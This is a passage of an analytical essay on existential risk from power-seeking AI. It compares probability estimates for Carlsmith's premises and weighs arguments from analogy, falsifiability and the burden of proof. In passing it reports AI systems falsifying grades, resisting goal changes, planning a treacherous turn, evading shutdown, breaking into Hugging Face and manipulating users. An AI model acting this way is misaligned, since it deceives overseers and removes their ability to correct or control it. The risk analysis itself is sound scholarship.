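Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave some of the highest and lowest estimates of all Carlsmith's reviewers. Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002 per cent, and the product of Kokotajlo's figures is about two million times that. Most of this gap comes from two premises. Kokotajlo's figure for alignment difficulty was 750 times Thorstad's (75 per cent against 0.1), and his figure for disempowerment was 190 times Thorstad's (95 per cent against 0.5). His figure was 4.5 times Thorstad's for incentives and three times for power-seeking. They gave almost the same figures for possibility (77 and 75 per cent) and the same figure for catastrophe (98 per cent).

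Good Judgment, a forecasting company, also asked *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, about the six premises. Carlsmith reports their median estimates from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
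| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, the last of which concerns the difficulty of alignment. Their probabilities for these three multiply to 42 per cent, compared with his 21 per cent. For the remaining three premises, their product is only about a fiftieth of his. They expected developers to find it hard to build safe systems, but thought people would usually stop the unsafe ones from doing great harm.

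When asked directly for the chance that all six premises are true, the superforecasters said 1 per cent, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual premises. The multiple-stage problem may again explain the gap, although the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products calculated for each forecaster.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat after seeing these results, but he didn't move far towards them. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, and was unsure how much a good record on short-term questions shows about forecasts for 2070. Some skilled forecasters also disagree with Good Judgment's. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites 13 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, who gave misaligned AI a 25 per cent chance of taking over by 2100, assuming no catastrophe before APS systems arrived.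 Rohin Shah entered his own figures in Carlsmith's argument before looking at Carlsmith's, and got 3 per cent. He later raised this to about 4 per cent in the Alignment Newsletter.

Longer discussion may not bring people much closer to agreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, arguing and forecasting. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

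The groups nearly agreed on whether AI would surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90 per cent chance and the worried group 88 per cent. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last two are part of the disempowerment premise, so that premise is a main source of disagreement here too.

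The institute also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, partly because the sceptics started so low. Evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten would move someone at 0.12 per cent only to about 1.2 per cent. Still, the sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theory, and the attack on Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration than anything they had in 2023.

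The two groups also started from different comparisons. The worried group noted that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents, while the sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly. These comparisons shape people's estimates before they consider the premises, which may be why eight weeks of argument about the premises changed so little.

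In the discussion of the results, one commenter suggests that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to go on as before. Another thinks this is probably right, but replies that a long argument is not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. Both points are reasonable. The worried group may have a good reason for making a complicated case, but doing so adds more steps that could be wrong.

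The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group put the chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. Much of their dispute is therefore about when things could go wrong and how badly, though they agree more here partly because the forecast covers a wider range of outcomes.

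In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied a much larger number of people through existing interviews. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which consists of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the disagreements that led to the others. Of these, 40 per cent were about causal claims, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and 11 per cent about values. The figure for current facts was about half the share expected from how often the speakers mentioned them.

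Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good systems to counter bad ones, much as spam filters counter spam. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine and says there is no second chance after an existential failure.

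The study is limited because guests on one podcast are not a sample of experts and speakers often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but this check covered only the extraction of arguments, not the classification of disagreements. Even so, the result agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's. Informed people disagree mostly about how AI will behave and whether people can stop it, so evidence could in principle change their minds.

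### What supports each premise

The premise about catastrophe is the exception, because it depends largely on values. Thorstad mentions philosophers who deny that a future without humans would be worse, for example because our descendants might suffer or because wiser beings might replace us. Carlsmith admits that he hadn't thought very much about this premise. He allows that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but wants people to choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them. Even replacing his estimate for this premise with the superforecasters' 40 per cent would cut his total by only a little more than half.

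Carlsmith illustrates the premise about incentives by imagining genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and will design vaccines in exchange for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, people would find it hard to resist using them, even if the chimpanzees might one day seize power. The comparison illustrates the premise well, but it is hardly needed now that companies are giving AI agents access to real systems.

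Power-seeking depends on some systems knowing that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This precondition is easy to overlook, but *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) states it as a separate claim. The claim has direct support, because today's models often output remarks that they may be in a test.

The disempowerment premise has the least direct evidence, because no AI system has come close to disempowering humanity. Carlsmith thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures and tighten the rules after each. He cites the retreat from nuclear power after accidents and the avoidance of human cloning as precedents for restraint. These are also analogies, and neither involves a technology that could try to prevent its own regulation. Both sides therefore rely most on analogy for the premise they disagree about most.

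The last column of the table is a judgement of how much support each premise would keep if nobody could use the comparisons.

| Premise | Support apart from analogy | Comparison used | What would remain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Measured progress in software, mathematics and hacking | Chimpanzee and human brains | Nearly everything |
| Incentives | Companies already sell agents that plan | Engineered chimpanzees | Nearly everything |
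| Alignment difficulty | Experiments in which training produced unintended goals; graders that falsified results | Evolution and contraception; space probes and reactors | A strong case that errors occur, a weak one that they are large |
| Power-seeking | Reasoning about means and ends; the incidents of July 2026 | Natural selection | A good case for limited power-seeking, a weak one for attempts at total control |
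| Disempowerment | AI's speed and ability to copy itself; people's growing reliance on it | Gorillas; the Spanish conquests; space probes and reactors | A possible mechanism, with no evidence of how often it would succeed |
| Catastrophe | Moral arguments about the value of humanity's future | Gorillas, as an illustration | Nearly everything, though people with different values may reject it |

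## The objection that the analogies outrun the evidence

Since the disempowerment premise relies so heavily on comparisons, a critic can fairly ask whether they are standing in for evidence that nobody has.

Matthew Barnett argued at length in 2024 that people offer analogies as arguments without a tested model of how advanced AI would behave, and that they choose whichever comparisons suit their conclusion. The following year he, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added that the theory behind the comparisons makes no predictions that could prove it wrong in time. The complaints are stronger together, because listeners can correct the impression left by a poor analogy if they also hear the opposite one or can wait for a forecast to fail.

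### Pictures in place of models

Barnett collected ten analogies. Stuart Russell compared building superhuman AI to inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves. The podcaster Rob Wiblin compared predicting future AI to predicting octopuses' behavior by studying sea snails, before any octopus exists. Yudkowsky described a chatbot as a character and the AI as the unseen actress playing her. Barnett accepts that analogies can explain an idea, but objects that they also introduce details nobody has established. For example, the actress analogy suggests that someone with her own aims is behind the chatbot, which is the point in dispute.

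Defenders answer that an analogy often has a more modest purpose, such as showing that something is possible or that a comforting thought is mistaken. Ajeya Cotra has relayed a comparison between training AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett agrees that the comparison works against the belief that a kind upbringing guarantees a safe adult, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to turn on people. The remaining dispute is over how audiences interpret such remarks, and neither side offers much evidence.

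Defenders also point out that critics use analogies. Barnett described a future in which AI systems are born into our society, fill roles that people have shaped for them, and befriend hundreds of millions of us. When a reader objected that this makes them sound like children, Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument. But when he and his colleagues criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, they did argue by analogy, using Microsoft and a child raised to condemn usury. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the same book, uses the analogy of markets, which predict shortages and steer resources without anyone controlling them, and have brought prosperity. If analogies are weak evidence, these are weak too, and discarding them all would leave people less sure of both safety and danger.

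Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, and the review in Reason objects that any sufficiently intelligent system will then shape the world by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them. The objection is fair, because a definition can't establish how machines will behave any more than an analogy can. The review also claims that language models have no ability to act in the world, and that the parts of AI agents that plan and act rely on traditional, interpretable techniques. But developers now train models to carry out long tasks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting in the world.

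### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett asked why Cotra chose a chimpanzee for the comparison when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. Grace counters the argument from gorillas by pointing out that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but have not won control over them in any sense.

Selecting which analogies to present can make mixed evidence look one-sided. Suppose ten comparisons fit AI equally well, five of them alarming and five reassuring. Someone who picked three at random would get three alarming ones only one time in twelve. An advocate who wants to alarm people will pick three alarming ones every time, so you learn almost nothing from them about the other seven.

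One reply to Barnett is that the retriever is the more selective example, because people have domesticated very few species. The geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large, plant-eating wild mammals, of which people had domesticated 14, or about 9 per cent. That rate may be too pessimistic for AI, because developers can redesign a model in a way that people could not redesign a zebra. Nearly all the animals that people have bred for thousands of years to live with them are fairly safe to keep. The success rate therefore ranges from about 9 to nearly 100 per cent, depending on which animals we count.

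Another reply proposed that people in such disputes may use analogies but should treat them as weak evidence, ranking below models and reference classes. If the two sides keep answering one reference class with another, they are exchanging analogies, because hardly anybody disputes a good reference class. Answering an analogy with a counter-analogy is fair, but the discussion should then move quickly to which similarities matter.

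This is mostly good advice. It ranks the experiments on goal misgeneralisation above the story about contraception, for instance. But a model deserves its higher rank only if it includes the features that matter. Turner's theorem is mathematically precise, yet dividing one harmless state into 98 changes what it predicts. The rule also can't settle much about disempowerment, because nobody has a tested model or an undisputed reference class for it. On that question, following the rule should make people less certain, but it doesn't give them a reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely.

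### When "AI is different"

Some critics complain that defenders of the argument are selective about analogies. When critics point out that engineers made aircraft safe, or that societies adapted to electricity, defenders reply that AI is different because a superintelligence could conceal its faults or find a way round any obstacle. Yet many of the same people still rely on the analogies with gorillas and the Spanish conquests, which also differ from AI. Because nobody has specified a superintelligence in detail, defenders can always find some difference and use it to dismiss a reassuring precedent, so no precedent can ever count against their conclusion.

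It is reasonable to reject a precedent when it differs from AI in a way that affects the conclusion. Electricity was never able to do mental work, so its history is a poor guide to whether AI will take over most of it. People go wrong when they use a difference to reject only the precedents they dislike. Each of the differences below weakens comparisons on both sides of the argument.

| How AI may differ | Reassuring comparison this weakens | Alarming comparison this weakens |
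|---|---|---|
| It could behave well on purpose during tests | Cars and aircraft | Reactors and space probes |
| It could be more intelligent than any group of people | Corporations and markets | The Spanish conquests |
| It did not inherit an animal's social instincts | Dogs and children | Chimpanzees |

### Predictions that could have failed

Barnett and colleagues note that the chapter in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for misalignment contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no experimental research. They ask for testable predictions about weaker systems, not for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof, and they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" without such predictions. They consider Yudkowsky and Soares's approach closer to theology than to science, because the two anticipated neither today's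 language models nor how easily developers would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way, and then said that their views had been compatible with the new evidence all along.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk and restates the book's arguments in a few sentences each. S.K. also replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so the theory does not imply that we should have caught one trying. This answers the criticism that we should have seen such attempts by now, but it makes the charge of unfalsifiability harder to answer, because good behaviour from weak systems can't count against a theory that predicts it.

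The answer Yudkowsky and Soares give about friendly chatbots dates from before those chatbots existed. In 2014 Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to win. He also wrote that a superintelligence might understand what its makers meant and still not care. So it is partly unfair to accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting the theory afterwards, although a prediction made early can still be very hard to test.

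Other early predictions are easier to check. Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 expected capable agents to resist changes to their goals. The models that falsified grades in Anthropic's experiment behaved somewhat like this. That is a success for the theory, since someone who thought AI systems would never care about changes to their goals would not have expected it. But neither man said how capable a system had to be or how often it would resist. If every model had graded honestly, a defender of the theory could have answered that the models were not yet capable enough.

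A forecast with a date and a probability is much harder to rescue. By early 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had both publicly estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent and Christiano 8. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. The weight of this result is

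probability Yudkowsky gave it / probability Christiano gave it = 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view of the pace of AI by at least two to one. The result has no bearing on what AI systems will want. Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would pass almost instantly from a village idiot's ability to Einstein's went wrong, so even his record on speed is mixed.

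Defenders add that a prediction is only risky compared with a rival view. People who worried about AI correctly expected agents when others expected passive tools like Google Maps. This doesn't count against optimists who also expected agents, and if optimists and pessimists expect the same events until the final outcome, neither view is more testable than the other. That is true, but it means the evidence so far cannot make anyone nearly certain of either view.

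Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Stockfish doesn't supply the missing evidence. We can be sure that Stockfish will beat an amateur because strong chess programs have done so many times, but nobody has observed a superintelligence in conflict with humanity.

One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues objects that many arguments about AI risk are logical, so it is silly to dismiss them for lacking experiments. The commenter adds that critics call laboratory demonstrations artificial, even though researchers meant them only to show that a danger is plausible. The second complaint is fair. The first is weaker because a logical argument still depends on its premises, and a premise about what gradient descent produces is a claim about the world that needs evidence.

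Neither side has said in advance what would count as an "alien" drive. Barnett and colleagues classify antisemitism and blackmail as human. S.K. cites a version of GPT-4o that became preoccupied with spirals and got users to post about them on Reddit. That is odd, but many human mystics have also been drawn to spirals. If people classify a behaviour as human or alien only after seeing it, that behaviour can't be used to test either theory.

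### Corporations

Grace tests the argument by replacing AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals such as making money, which is not the same as human well-being. They can do things that no individual could, and they seek power. The argument would then seem to show that corporations will take control of the future and leave it about as bad as an empty universe. They do cause problems, but few people expect them to destroy humanity. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much as it stands.

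She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or are not intelligent or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the original argument should then state these conditions, so that we can check whether AI meets them. This demand is useful because we can't learn whether AI meets them by studying corporations. Adding employees makes a corporation harder to coordinate, for example, but copies of one AI model might work together better.

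Corporations have also behaved worse when nobody stronger could stop them. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the English East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By the early nineteenth century, the company had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India. The British government took over its territories in 1858. Modern companies are less dangerous partly because governments would not let them keep such an army.

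*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that governments are the better comparison, because the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power over their own people, with disastrous results, although none has ruled everybody or lasted forever. The author imagines another Earth where no organisation is larger than a family, and says that if its people asked us whether forming bigger ones would be safe, it would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations.

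Grace's example refutes the idea that any powerful system with imperfect goals leads to extinction. But no corporation or government has ever been able to overpower everyone else, so the example doesn't refute the narrower claim that a system with that ability would use it if its goals were bad enough. The argument therefore depends again on the disempowerment premise, and on whether institutions or other AI systems could restrain the most powerful one.

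### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have investigated an unprecedented catastrophe before. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might become hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared two rates. The fire could spread only if

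energy released by fusion per second > energy lost to the surroundings per second

They calculated that it could not. Three years later the project tested its first bomb.

In a fuller report in 1946, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the hot gas would radiate energy away faster than fusion replaced it. They could show this without simulating the whole atmosphere because they knew the main processes involved, and because nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Even so, they called for further work, since the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

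A calculation can also leave out something important. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The 1942 calculation would have been worthless if it had missed a similar reaction, but it was still much better than arguing about which analogy fit the bomb.

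### Whether anyone could do the same for AI

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need to test an argument for extinction. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true. In their example, someone argues that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't test that argument, however accurate it is in other ways. They apply the same reasoning to each step of an argument about AI.

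| Step in the argument | What a model has to include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify what they value perfectly | Ideas such as "happy" or "harm" that are not basic parts of the model | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a wrong goal has reason to use almost anything as a resource | Surroundings that the AI can take apart | A virtual meeting space full of inert objects |
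| Extreme disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction | A racing game in which the worst result is a crashed boat |
| A powerful AI gets round restrictions | At least one way round, such as people to manipulate or the ability to copy itself | A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

The model must also be an honest attempt to represent reality. To prove anything with it, experts must be able to work out a nearly optimal strategy for each goal they want to study. The real world meets every condition except the last. Simple models such as Turner's rooms and corridors easily meet that condition, but they contain no people and nothing to take apart.

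Each added condition seems to make a model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that an informative model may be too complex to analyse rigorously. Experiments might not solve this problem, because they could require building increasingly powerful AI. Human extinction caused by AI might then be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

Kovarik and colleagues offer this as a possibility but do not prove it. The physicists of 1942 succeeded by finding a limit, and researchers can sometimes do the same for AI. If a model can't do something that every route to a takeover requires, its goals hardly matter to whether it could take over. This approach works for weak systems but fails for a superintelligence, which by definition has few such limits. Kovarik and colleagues also note that their hypothesis assumes unlimited optimisation, which may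 never be achievable. They add that researchers might split the problem into smaller parts that are simple enough to model. The experiments on how training produces wrong goals already do this for one part.

A danger isn't likely just because scientists can't yet detect it. Without a model, neither side should claim the confidence that the physicists got from the calculation.

### The burden of proof

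Reason and Homeland Security Newswire both say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Homeland Security Newswire adds that we can learn little about an outcome's probability from its severity. Both points count heavily against the claim that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, but much less against the weaker claim that the chance is too high to ignore. A company's claim that it can safely build something more capable than all of humanity is also extraordinary.

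In 1942 the people building the bomb accepted that they had to show it would not ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance were more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, even the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, or 1,200 in a million, which is 400 times Compton's limit. The comparison is loose because the sceptics' figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, but their estimate cannot be used to show that AI meets Compton's standard.

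People often have to act before they can prove anything. A precaution is worth taking if

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe > cost of the precaution

If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the cost of preventing it, lowering its probability by more than 0.01 percentage points justifies that cost, so nobody needs to show that the catastrophe is likely. But if someone assumes that the harm is a trillion times larger, the same formula justifies almost any sacrifice for a reduction in probability too small to estimate. Homeland Security Newswire is right that extinction distorts the arithmetic in this way.

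Precautions can be dangerous too. According to Reason, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, with airstrikes if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. The probability that this would prevent extinction needs as much scrutiny as the probability that AI would cause it. Letting outside inspectors into an AI laboratory is far less dangerous, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

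The burden of proof also depends on who can obtain the evidence. Most people can't examine the strongest models and have to trust those who build them. In September 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. If that hasn't happened by September 2027, Amodei can say that he only called it possible. He could make the warning testable by giving a probability and publishing the results that led him to it. Anthropic is in a much better position to do that than its critics are to prove him wrong.
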